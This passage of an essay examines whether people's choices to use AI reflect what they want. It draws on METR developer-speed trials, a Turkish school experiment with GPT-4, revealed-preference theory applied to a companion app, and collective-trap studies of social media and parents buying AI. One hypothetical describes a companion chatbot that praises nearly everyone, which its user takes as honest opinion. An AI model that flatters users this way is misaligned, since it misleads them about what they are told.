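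The developers might still have used AI if they had known it slowed them down. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and a large share kept using Cursor. These developers thought AI made their work easier and also saved them 20 minutes, when it actually took them 19 minutes longer. Some people would happily accept that in exchange for easier work. The trial measured the extra time, but only the developers could say whether the easier work was worth it.

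### Refusing to work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR paid ten of the original developers and 47 new ones to work on tasks they chose, again allowing AI on some tasks and not on others. This table shows METR's estimates from both studies.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
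|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so on their own these results are compatible with AI making no difference. METR also considers them unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made both problems worse.

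A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves her an hour on each of six, which she submits to the experiment. She holds back the other four because she thinks AI would save her five hours on each. The experiment finds a 10% saving whether or not she is right about those four. If she is right, AI saves her 26% of her time across all ten tasks. If she is as wrong as the developers were in early 2025, and AI adds two hours to each of the four, it makes her 2% slower overall.

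Her refusal could come from knowledge or from error, and the experiment cannot show which, because she held back the tasks that would settle it. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. That judgment assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps most, which is plausible, since people can misjudge an average effect and still know which jobs suit a tool. METR also concluded from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. A refusal in 2026 is therefore more likely to reflect knowledge than one in early 2025.

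Some refusals may have little to do with speed. One developer told METR that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. A passenger may prefer the Uber even when traffic makes it slower than walking. A developer from the first trial, which found the slowdown, hesitated to join the second because "I really like using AI!" He presumably knew the first trial's result, so his reluctance is a rough example of an informed preference, though the tools had changed in the meantime.

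METR's later studies do not require anyone to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month. METR regards the salary figure as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the value of faster work. The survey did not check anyone's estimate against measured times, so it can't show whether the error of early 2025 persists.

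METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, does measure performance. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone had AI and nobody chose the task, which avoids the problem of the refusals. But the pilot therefore measures the advantage of the newer model over the older one, not of AI over working without it.

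### Pupils who did not notice that they had learned less

Pupils who use AI can overlook a loss of learning, much as the programmers overlooked a loss of time. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without any help.

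Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but not the full answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and common mistakes.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
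|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues found little sign that GPT Base taught the pupils bad mathematics, even though it gave a correct answer only about half the time. When it tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users did worse on that problem but lost no extra marks on the matching exam question. The more likely explanation is that the pupils, whose most common message was "What is the answer?", copied the answers without working through them.

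After each exam, the researchers asked pupils how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than pupils without AI. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although their scores were no higher. If pupils chose their own study tools, they would notice nothing about their learning that gave them a reason to avoid GPT Base, and a harmful tool could spread because its users cannot see the harm. But GPT Tutor users rated the practice sessions as more useful than pupils without AI did, while GPT Base users' ratings were not reliably different from those of pupils without AI. So pupils' impressions might have favored the better tool, though none of them tried both.

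The pupils also said how many minutes of the exam they would give up in exchange for AI help. Those who had used GPT Base offered over two minutes more than pupils without AI, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered nearly four minutes more. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils may overvalue these tools. But pupils who have learned less mathematics have more reason to want help in the exam, so their offers could be sensible even though the tool had done harm.

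Together, the METR trials and the school experiment show that people can be wrong about what AI does for them. But the researchers did not then tell a random group the results and see what they chose, as Allcott and Taubinsky did with light bulbs, so these studies don't show how many people would use AI less if they knew its actual effects.

### Choosing the relevant facts

Anyone who did run that experiment would first have to decide what to tell people. For the pupils, the drop in exam scores seems the obvious fact. But marks from the practice problems counted towards their final grades too. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.137 and lowered exam scores by 0.054. A pupil's combined mark would therefore rise unless the exam counted for more than about 72% of it:

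$$0.137\,(1 - w) = 0.054\,w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.137}{0.191} \approx 0.72$$

Two pupils could both know all of this and choose differently, because one who mainly wanted good grades that term could still choose GPT Base, while one who wanted to learn mathematics could refuse it. Which fact is relevant depends on what the person wants, so a researcher who picks the fact for them has already made part of the judgment.

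The same happens with work. METR distinguishes the effect of AI on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work, and warns that these effects can differ substantially. A researcher may use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but without AI she might not have built it, because it isn't worth much. Workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a median speed-up of three times, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. An information experiment that gave people the first figure could make AI look better than one that gave them the second, even though neither would tell them anything false.

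A reasonable precaution is to ask people what they hope to get from a tool before showing them any results, and then give them the facts relevant to those hopes. This leaves out facts they would have cared about if they had thought of them. Some philosophers try to account for such facts by imagining a person who knows everything, but no experiment can give participants that knowledge.

### Whose word should count?

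Bronnenberg and colleagues could use pharmacists as an informed benchmark because they had tested the pharmacists' knowledge. Comparable experts on AI are harder to identify. Before METR's first trial, experts in machine learning forecast that AI would cut the developers' time by 38%, and experts in economics forecast 39%. Both groups were further from the truth than the developers, who forecast 24%. If a researcher had used these experts as the benchmark, the developers would have seemed too pessimistic about AI.

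METR's own staff may come closer, because they know about the gap between perceived and measured speed. In METR's survey, they reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but it also considers that they may give the old finding too much weight, or that their work is different. However, METR asked staff what they gained from AI, whereas the shopping records showed what pharmacists bought. Staff who report small gains may still use AI heavily.

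The companies that build AI often have the best data and reasons to keep it private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside researchers extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the public still has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

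### Disputed facts and old ones

Later evidence on learning complicates the Turkish result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and still did somewhat better a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it do the writing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, helped pupils in British classrooms correct misconceptions as well as human tutors did.

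Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning program. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, and after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent learning from them fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. In surveys, students report little change in their study habits, so this is another effect that people may not notice in themselves.

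These findings do not necessarily contradict one another, because the tools and the ways of using them differed. An informed pupil would therefore know that AI tends to help when it makes her think and to hurt when it saves her from thinking, and she would know how uncertain this is. Being correctly informed about a disputed question includes knowing that it is disputed, so an experimenter who presents one side as settled is misinforming people.

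Sometimes experts disagree about how much a tool helps, but the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. The man with the $20 tool should cancel if it saves him less than $20 worth of time. If every credible estimate lies between $10 and $18, the informed baseline implies that he should cancel, whichever estimate is right. If the estimates run from $15 to $30, the baseline doesn't settle whether he should cancel. A critic may say that the man "would" cancel if informed, but the estimates don't support that claim.

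Facts about AI also go out of date unusually fast. A developer who gave up AI in July 2025 after reading METR's first trial, which found that it slowed developers down, would have been acting on good evidence. By the following February, METR thought AI's effect on developers' speed had likely improved since the trial, so if he had not checked again, his choice may have become a mistake. Any claim about informed preference should therefore name the tool and the date. This narrows the claim, but it also stops critics from using a slowdown in 2025 to dismiss what people choose in 2026.

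### When information changes more than beliefs

The information method treats any change in choice as the correction of a mistake. This is right only if the information does nothing except inform people and direct their attention to the facts. Allcott and Taubinsky call such information a "pure nudge", and say that relying on this assumption is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, a leaflet about sleep that shows an exhausted woman staring at her phone might put people off chatbots by making them feel ashamed, even if they already knew every fact in it.

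Researchers can test whether a message does more than correct beliefs by asking people what they believe before they see it. If it changes the choices of people who already had the facts right, it has had some other effect. It may have shamed them, or it may have reminded them of something they knew but were not thinking about, which seems a more legitimate influence. Researchers cannot tell which happened from people's choices alone.

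The case is harder when a false belief produces part of the benefit. Bronnenberg and colleagues note that branded aspirin may relieve headaches better because people believe it does, in which case telling them the truth could leave them worse off. Chatbots can work the same way. Suppose the woman who talks to one every night is cheered by its praise because she thinks it is an honest opinion. When she learns that it praises nearly everyone, the praise stops cheering her and she deletes the app. Her informed preference is clearly to do without it, but the information also took away the real good mood she used to go to bed in. Whether she was better off before depends on whether she would want to be cheered up by a mistake, and she can't settle that by learning more about the chatbot.

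## When choices conflict, who may say which of them count?

A person can have all the facts about a product and still choose it at one time and reject it at another. Her choices then support two conclusions about what she wants, and anyone interpreting them will be tempted to keep the conclusion they like. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel worked out how much we can conclude without favoring either choice, and their framework makes it easy to see when someone has favored one.

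### Friend, app or feed

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a set of options *X* together with a frame *f*. A frame is any feature of the choosing that may affect what a person picks but is not part of what she gets, such as the hour at which she decides or which option is the default. Write *C*(*X*, *f*) for what she picks, and *G* for the collection of choice situations that count as evidence of what she wants. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x P\* y*, if she never picks *y* when *x* is available:

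$$x \, P^* \, y \iff y \notin C(X, f) \ \text{ for every } (X, f) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Suppose a woman can spend the hour from 11 pm on the phone with a friend, talking to a companion app (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner), or scrolling social media. On some days she has to commit to one of these at noon, and on others she decides at 11 pm.

| Her options for 11 pm | Choosing at noon | Choosing at 11 pm |
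|---|---|---|
| Friend or app | Friend | App |
| Friend or feed | Friend | Friend |
| App or feed | App | App |
| All three | Friend | App |

She never picks the feed when she could have the friend or the app, so both rank above it. The friend and the app are unranked relative to each other, because she sometimes picks each over the other. By this baseline, she is better off if the app replaces an hour she used to spend on the feed, but we can't tell whether she is better off if it replaces an hour with her friend. So two apps with equally many users could deserve different assessments, depending on what their users did with that time before.

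Suppose a critic says that people choose badly late at night and removes the 11 pm choices from *G*. The friend then ranks first, the app second and the feed last. If an admirer of the app removes the noon choices instead, the app comes first. The woman made the same choices in both cases, so the rankings differ only because different choices were removed.

The same method can put a range on a price. Suppose the least she would take to give up one night's conversation with the app is $8 if she decides at noon and $15 if she decides at 11 pm. The conversation is then worth between $8 and $15 to her. She gains if it costs $5 and loses if it costs $20, but at $10 her choices don't determine whether she gains or loses. In the American survey, users said what they would take to give up AI tools for a month starting the next morning, so their answers were probably closer to her noon price.

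The ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it can't be circular. Suppose she never picked the app when the friend was available, the feed when the app was available, or the friend when the feed was available. Faced with all three, she would have to pick one, and any pick would break this pattern. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking more decisive than *P\** must overrule some choice in *G*. Ranking the friend above the app, for instance, would mean judging her 11 pm choice worse than another option she had.

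This property is a problem for selection claims, because as long as every choice counts, nobody can use *P\** to show that a person freely adopted an AI system when she had a better option. The most critical result it allows is that the two options are "unranked". Revealed preference used as a definition would instead count her 11 pm choice as proof that she wanted the app more. But to show with *P\** that the app is worse for her than the friend, a critic needs a reason to exclude some of her choices.

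### When do two choices really conflict?

The woman's choices conflict only because they concern the same hour. If she had lunch with her friend at noon and talked to the app at 11 pm, she might simply like different company at different times of day.

Bernheim and Rangel separate frames from options by imagining that somebody else chooses on a person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so its color belongs to the option, but "chosen by her at 11 pm" stops being true when someone else chooses, so it belongs to the frame. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, treats hunger as part of the frame when a person feels it while ordering, but as part of the good when she feels it while eating. Loneliness is likewise part of the frame when she feels it while deciding, but an hour with the app when she is lonely is a different good from an hour with it when she isn't.

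A company's log records when people opened an AI app, but not what they would have chosen to do with that hour if they had decided earlier. The limits people set for themselves would be a better source. If a man sets his phone at noon to block the app after 11 pm, then turns the block off at 11 pm, he leaves a record of both choices.

### Reasons for discarding a choice

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices, but want the reasons stated openly. They considered several reasons in 2008, and the one they developed most is that the person misperceived her options because she overlooked some, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly forecast what would follow. In their example, a man picks one thing when his options are described aloud and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have good reason to trust the first choice more.

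Their most ambitious example is addiction. They argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that choices made near those cues rest on faulty predictions. Extending this argument to companion apps and their notifications would require separate evidence. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a 2025 paper on brain data and policy, warns that high activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, does not directly measure a person's welfare, because the signals depend on context. If a scan showed high activity in the woman's striatum when the app chimed, we still could not tell from it whether to discard her choice.

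Bernheim and Rangel are more cautious about their other candidate criteria for which choices count. An analyst might keep the choices that fit together and drop the anomalies, but any single choice is coherent by itself, so somebody has to decide how large a pattern must be to count. Or the analyst might trust simple choices over complicated ones. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when one other flavor is on offer but takes nothing when there are thirty.

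The analyst could also follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions, but the result depends on whether we count hours or decisions. Suppose the woman would choose the friend at any hour except 11 pm, but nearly always leaves the decision until then. She would choose the friend at most hours, yet most of her actual decisions favor the app. An unusual frame may also be the one in which she thinks most clearly.

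Asking the woman which of her choices she wants us to respect doesn't settle the conflict, because her answer can depend on when we ask. At noon she answers from the same distance as when she chose the friend, and at 11 pm she answers in the mood in which she chose the app. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a choice between choices is just another choice, with its own frame and no special authority over the others.

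They don't think noon is obviously the better time either, because distance may protect her from a passing temptation but may also make her forget what being alone at 11 pm is like. Bernheim later suggested that economists who always favor the long-term view may be successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

Bernheim later changed his account of why choices deserve respect. In the 2008 paper, choices guided the analyst simply because they were choices. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) starts instead from people's judgments. The analyst should defer to a person's direct judgments, which are about things the person cares about for their own sake, because nobody else is in a position to correct them. Indirect judgments, which are about the means to those things, deserve deference only if they are correctly informed.

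He still accepts discarding a choice for any reason that is stated openly and based on evidence, but he now defines a mistake more strictly. The person must have misunderstood her options or their results, given the information available to her, and she must choose differently once the misunderstanding is gone. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it holding bananas, but it holds pears. Her choice is a mistake only if she would have taken the red box, which holds apples, had she remembered correctly. If she prefers pears to apples, she would have picked the yellow box anyway, so her choice was not a mistake even though her reason for it was wrong.

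Regret alone does not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may just have changed her mind, and Bernheim sees no reason to prefer the later view to the earlier one. But if she says that she forgot about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified a mistake. The same distinction applies to people who regret their use of AI.

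A conflict between choices isn't enough to show that one of them is a mistake. Bernheim criticizes a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, which found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. They treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistaken. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, and Bernheim points out that the new tags may have changed what shoppers were thinking about, for instance by reminding them that they were handing money to the government, without correcting any error.

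His own work with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi shows how much evidence he wants. They offered people pairs of investments that paid the same amount under different descriptions. One kind of pair would be $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days:

$$10 \times 1.06^{15} \approx 23.97$$

Suppose a man would pay different amounts for two identical investments because the first is described in terms of compound interest and the second is not. If he also fails a test on compound interest, there are grounds for discarding the amount he would pay for the first and keeping the amount he would pay for the second. A researcher could do the same with AI subscriptions by describing one plan as "first month free, then $20 a month" and an identical one as "$220 for the first year", then testing whether people understood the first description.

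Under the 2016 test, no one may discard the woman's 11 pm choice of the app just because she is tired or lonely. But she might choose the app because she thinks her friend would resent a late call, forgetting that the friend has told her several times she would love one. If she would phone once she remembered this, her original choice was a mistake.

Bernheim also rules out critics who claim to know what a person really prefers no matter what that person chooses. He imagines an economist who notices that a man never orders salad and theorizes that he prefers salad but habit stops him from ordering it. Bernheim does not accept this theory if there is no setting in which the man would order salad. A critic of companion apps should likewise be able to name a setting in which the woman would choose her friend over the app.

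### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the dispute over paternalism famous with their work on nudges. These are reminders, warnings, defaults and other measures that steer people without taking options away. They proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) defends this test in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* but admits that some cases are harder than others.

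The test is easiest to apply when people already know what they want. A man with heart disease who wants to take his pills but forgets is glad of a text message from his doctor. The test also works for people who know they have trouble controlling themselves, such as a smoker trying to quit. Robert Sugden, an economist and the test's best-known critic, had guessed that few people would admit to such trouble. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70% said they did. But we can't tell from this which of their choices they would disown. The woman might agree that she has a problem with snacks and see nothing wrong with the app.

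Hard cases arise when the nudge creates the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employer enrolls Mary in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. In a parallel world the employer enrolls her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, and she likes that one just as well. Both defaults pass the test. Similarly, a phone company's customers might be content with a companion app on the home screen, but they might have been equally content with a list of their friends there. Sunstein concedes that choosing between such defaults requires some direct judgment about people's welfare. The test still rules out defaults that people come to dislike, but it can't show which of two popular defaults people wanted.

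In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein use the phrase "as judged by themselves" in two ways. One covers many cases but no longer rejects paternalism, while the other is a meaningful claim about what people want but covers far fewer cases. Sunstein replies that the test was meant to constrain paternalism, not to rebut the charge of it. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2018) stands by his criticism and says that either reading, used consistently, would have made Thaler and Sunstein's book less persuasive.

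The GPS comparison depends on distinguishing routes from destinations. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that Bernheim's version of this distinction protects many choices, because few of the choices that regulators deal with are about ultimate ends. Even a taste for apples may be a view about what will be pleasant or healthy. If the woman values talking to the app for its own sake, her choice is a direct judgment, and Bernheim would leave it alone. If she values it as a way to feel less alone, someone with evidence about loneliness could say that she has picked the wrong route. The evidence could be the same in both cases, so a critic who decides which description fits her has a great deal of power over whether her choice counts.

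Sunstein goes further than Bernheim. He wants regulators to presume that informed, unbiased choices deserve respect, but to be able to set that presumption aside, with great caution, when people's ends would make their lives go badly. His standard may be defensible as public policy, but it no longer measures what people want, and a selection claim depends on that measure.

### The inner rational agent

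Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. They object that it pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

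Sugden developed the criticism in a 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*. People in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at eye level. On Sugden's account, the position of the food draws their attention to some of its features, such as taste or healthiness, and they give those features more weight. This explains choosing cake and choosing fruit equally well, without assuming a hidden ranking that one choice expresses and the other distorts. The same may be true of the woman with the app, who thinks at noon of how her friend makes her laugh and at 11 pm of how little she would have to explain to the app. Correcting her errors might not change either choice.

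Hausman (2022) makes the related point in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that nobody can call a choice flawed without a standard of correctness. He argues that purified preferences can't be that standard for Thaler and Sunstein, because behavioral economists themselves have found that people have no stable ranking to recover.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a possible reply, arguing that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, roughly the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together. But the woman could coherently put either the friend or the app first. Coherence requires her to drop one of her choices but doesn't settle which.

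Sugden's alternative is to stop ranking the things people choose and to judge the opportunities they have. If *A* and *B* are sets of options, his opportunity criterion is

$$A \subsetneq B \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ is better for her than } A$$

Launching a companion app therefore makes things better for a woman who could previously choose only between her friend and the feed, whatever she then does at 11 pm. If the app launches and her friend stops taking calls, the criterion gives no answer, because neither her old set of options nor her new one contains the other. The criterion doesn't require knowing what she wants, and it gives a clear meaning to one kind of selection claim, that AI systems spread while people's options shrink. But while her friend is still available, it can't support a claim that she is choosing something she doesn't want.

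It also leaves open what counts as having an option. Microsoft's Australian subscribers technically still had the option of a plan without Copilot, even if they didn't know about it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard for economies with very capable AI: people must have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences and be able to refuse or leave. The situation of subscribers who didn't know about the cheaper plan would probably not meet this standard. But to apply it, researchers again have to judge which options are meaningful and how much people understand.

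### Conflicts without mistakes

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of Sugden's criticism but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives it. She begins with a dilemma for anyone who appeals to hidden preferences. If these preferences already exist in people's heads, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a complete set of them. If they are what people would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. For example, if a woman would have no wish to read if she already knew everything, we could not infer from this whether reading is worthwhile for her as she is.

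Thoma's way out is to base welfare on people's desires about the features of their options, and to treat preferences as something they construct from those desires when they have to choose. Imagine that the woman cares about company and about being able to say anything she likes. Give her friend 9 points for company and 3 for candor, the app 5 and 8, and the feed 1 and 2. If *w* is the weight she puts on company, the scores are

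$$\text{friend} = 3 + 6w, \qquad \text{app} = 8 - 3w, \qquad \text{feed} = 2 - w$$

With a weight of 0.7 at noon, the friend scores 7.2 and the app 5.9. With a weight of 0.4 at 11 pm, the app scores 6.8 and the friend 5.4. The feed never scores highest at any weight between 0 and 1. Nobody could measure these numbers this precisely, but they show how her choices can conflict even when she has made no mistake. Unambiguous choice is good evidence because it suggests that one option serves her desires better however she weighs them. Where her choices conflict, her desires may not be precise enough to determine which option serves her better.

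I think the reply answers the charge that Bernheim and Rangel need an inner rational agent, because they don't have to say that the woman has a true preference between the friend and the app. But this means they can't rank the two, and that comparison is the one that worries critics of companion apps. "Unranked" can mean either that there is no fact about which she wants more, or that there is one but nobody has enough evidence to establish it. Thoma accepts both as reasons for withholding a verdict, since she thinks the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to set a person's choice aside.

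She ends by pointing out that correcting people's mistakes about means, though milder than correcting their ends, is still paternalism. If respect for people requires us to defer to them even when they are wrong about what is good for them, she is unsure why it should allow us to overrule them when they are wrong about how to get it.

### Describing a gap and acting on it

Most of this dispute is about what governments and employers may do to people. A selection claim only describes what is happening, for example that an app is spreading among people who would rather have spent the time with a friend. Reporting that a woman committed at noon to spending the time with her friend, then picked the app at 11 pm, doesn't require anyone to block the app, tax it or move it off her home screen.

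A gap between what people choose and what they would choose if better informed is not enough reason by itself to intervene. Allcott and Taubinsky found such a gap in lighting purchases, for example, but it didn't justify a ban on incandescent bulbs.

The distinction only partly answers the charge of paternalism, because a researcher can substitute his own judgment for the woman's in his description without interfering with her. He does so if he discards her 11 pm choices because he disapproves of talking to machines, but not if he discards them because she held a false belief and chose differently once she learned the truth. So whether a description is paternalistic depends on why the researcher discards the choices.

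A researcher who has no good grounds for discounting either choice can report the result under each assumption. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 450 pick the app over a friend at both noon and 11 pm, 300 pick the friend both times, and 250 switch from the friend to the app. At 11 pm, 700 people are using the app. If only noon choices count, 250 of those 700, or 36%, want the app less than the friend they could have chosen. If only 11 pm choices count, none of them do. If both count, the choices of those 250 don't rank either option above the other. Anyone who says that a third of users don't want the app is counting only the noon choices and needs a reason for ignoring the 11 pm ones.

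The app's defenders also need to justify which choices they count. A company that cites its usage figures as proof that people want its product is counting the choices users make at 11 pm and leaving out the ones they make at noon.

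## What if people use AI mainly because others do?

A person can consistently choose to use a product, know every relevant fact about it, and still wish that nobody had it. The choice and the wish are compatible if going without the product gets worse as more people use it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are applying for the same jobs, and a free AI tool would let each send a hundred tailored applications instead of ten. If only Ana uses it, she gets most of the interviews. If both use it, neither has an advantage, recruiters skim everything, and both have to keep sending a hundred. The table shows how much better or worse off each would be than if neither used the tool.

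| | Ben doesn't use it | Ben uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't use it | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −5, Ben 3 |
| Ana uses it | Ana 3, Ben −5 | Ana −2, Ben −2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana is 3 better off with the tool. It takes her from 0 to 3 if he doesn't use it, and from −5 to −2 if he does. Ben is in the same position, so both use it and end up at −2. If neither had used it, they would have stayed at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither has made a mistake, and more information wouldn't help.

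Economists usually measure what a product is worth to its users by consumer surplus, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, explain why that measure misses Ana's problem. Write *u*(*x*, *X*) for what a person gets when she uses a product (*x* = 1) or doesn't (*x* = 0) and a share *X* of other people use it, and *p* for the price. Two different measures are then possible:

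$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1, X) - p - u(0, X)$$

$$\text{market surplus} = u(1, X) - p - u(0, 0)$$

Individual surplus, the usual measure, compares using the product with not using it while everyone else carries on as before, so Ana's is −2 − (−5) = 3. Market surplus compares her life now with a world in which nobody has the product, and hers is −2. A researcher who added up individual surplus would find that Ana and Ben had gained 6, when together they have lost 4. The two measures agree only if being without the product feels the same however many other people have it. The Stanford team's estimate that AI is worth $172 billion a year to Americans adds up individual surplus, because each offer took away only the respondent's own access.

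Measuring market surplus requires a choice between worlds, meaning a choice about whether everyone or no one has a product.

### A campus without TikTok

Bursztyn and colleagues tried to remove an app from a campus, since no experiment could remove it everywhere. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram three questions about deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate alone, then how much she would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate.

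In the third question, one student could decide for everyone. If the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university, they might pick one at random and let her decide whether to deactivate all participants' accounts, including her own. A student who wanted this could show how much she wanted it by turning down money. She might, for example, choose between having everyone leave and having everyone stay while she received an extra $40. If she chose deactivation and then sneaked back onto the app, the researchers would end the deactivation early for everyone.

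| | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Only she leaves | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| She leaves after the others are asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including her | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

So the average user valued her own account but would also have paid to have everyone, herself included, off the app. The finding is stronger for TikTok, where 60% of users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. For Instagram, 46% did, and the median user valued its presence at about $10, so the negative average comes from a minority who put large negative values on it.

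The middle row suggests that a voluntary pact to quit would not hold, because students wanted nearly $40 to leave even with most of their classmates gone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, students who agreed to quit together would each have a reason to stay.

The researchers put the same questions to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, and the market surplus stayed positive. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same four economists, reports that only 5% of respondents would rather live in a world without such apps. The method therefore doesn't give a negative result for every product. But the value of navigation apps also fell when the question changed from one person leaving to everyone leaving, though by less than Instagram's did. Part of the fall for Instagram may therefore come from something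 other than fear of missing out, such as a dislike of big technology companies.

The researchers never recruited two thirds of the students at any university, so no campus-wide deactivation took place, and they admit that their wording came close to deception. They do have evidence that students believed it might happen. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching two thirds at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less negative about the app.

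Selection is a more serious problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would rather live in a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The average among those who agreed was only −$6, so the average for all student users of Instagram could easily be positive.

### Parents and homework

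In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in AI. In spring 2025 they ran two experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers, the first in the United States and the second also in Britain and Canada. Each parent stated the most money they would give up for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. A computer then drew a cash bonus at random. If the parent's bid was higher than the bonus, they received the subscription. Otherwise they received the cash.

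This makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. If a mother values the subscription at $25 but bids $40, and the computer draws $30, she ends up with something worth $25 to her when she could have had $30.

Each parent made four bids, one each for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state using AI. Bids rose by $1.83 for each ten-percentage-point increase in use. The average bid was about $23, so the trend implies bids of roughly $17 when 20% of other teenagers use AI and $28 when 80% do, an increase of more than 60%.

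All parents in the first experiment read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. A random half also read about the Turkish pupils whose maths scores fell. This warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on students' thinking skills by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to turn an expected benefit into an expected harm. But it lowered their bids by only 36 cents, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.747), although the data are compatible with a modest drop of up to about $2.50.

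The researchers then asked whether parents would prefer it if "no student was allowed to use AI tools" and all learned as they did before. Of the parents who had read the warning, 57% said yes, compared with 44% of the others. The warning made parents more likely to want AI removed from everyone's schooling, but it barely changed their willingness to buy it for their own child.

That combination makes sense if parents are in Ana's position. A father may believe that AI will weaken his son's reasoning in the long run and still not want him to be the only boy in the class without it.

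These answers differ in how much depended on them.

| What parents told the researchers | What depended on it |
|---|---|
| Their bid for a subscription | One parent in 100 won the prize or the cash |
| Their guess at AI's effect on test scores | $1 if the guess was close |
| Whether they would prefer no student to use AI | Nothing |
| Why they let their own child use it | Nothing |

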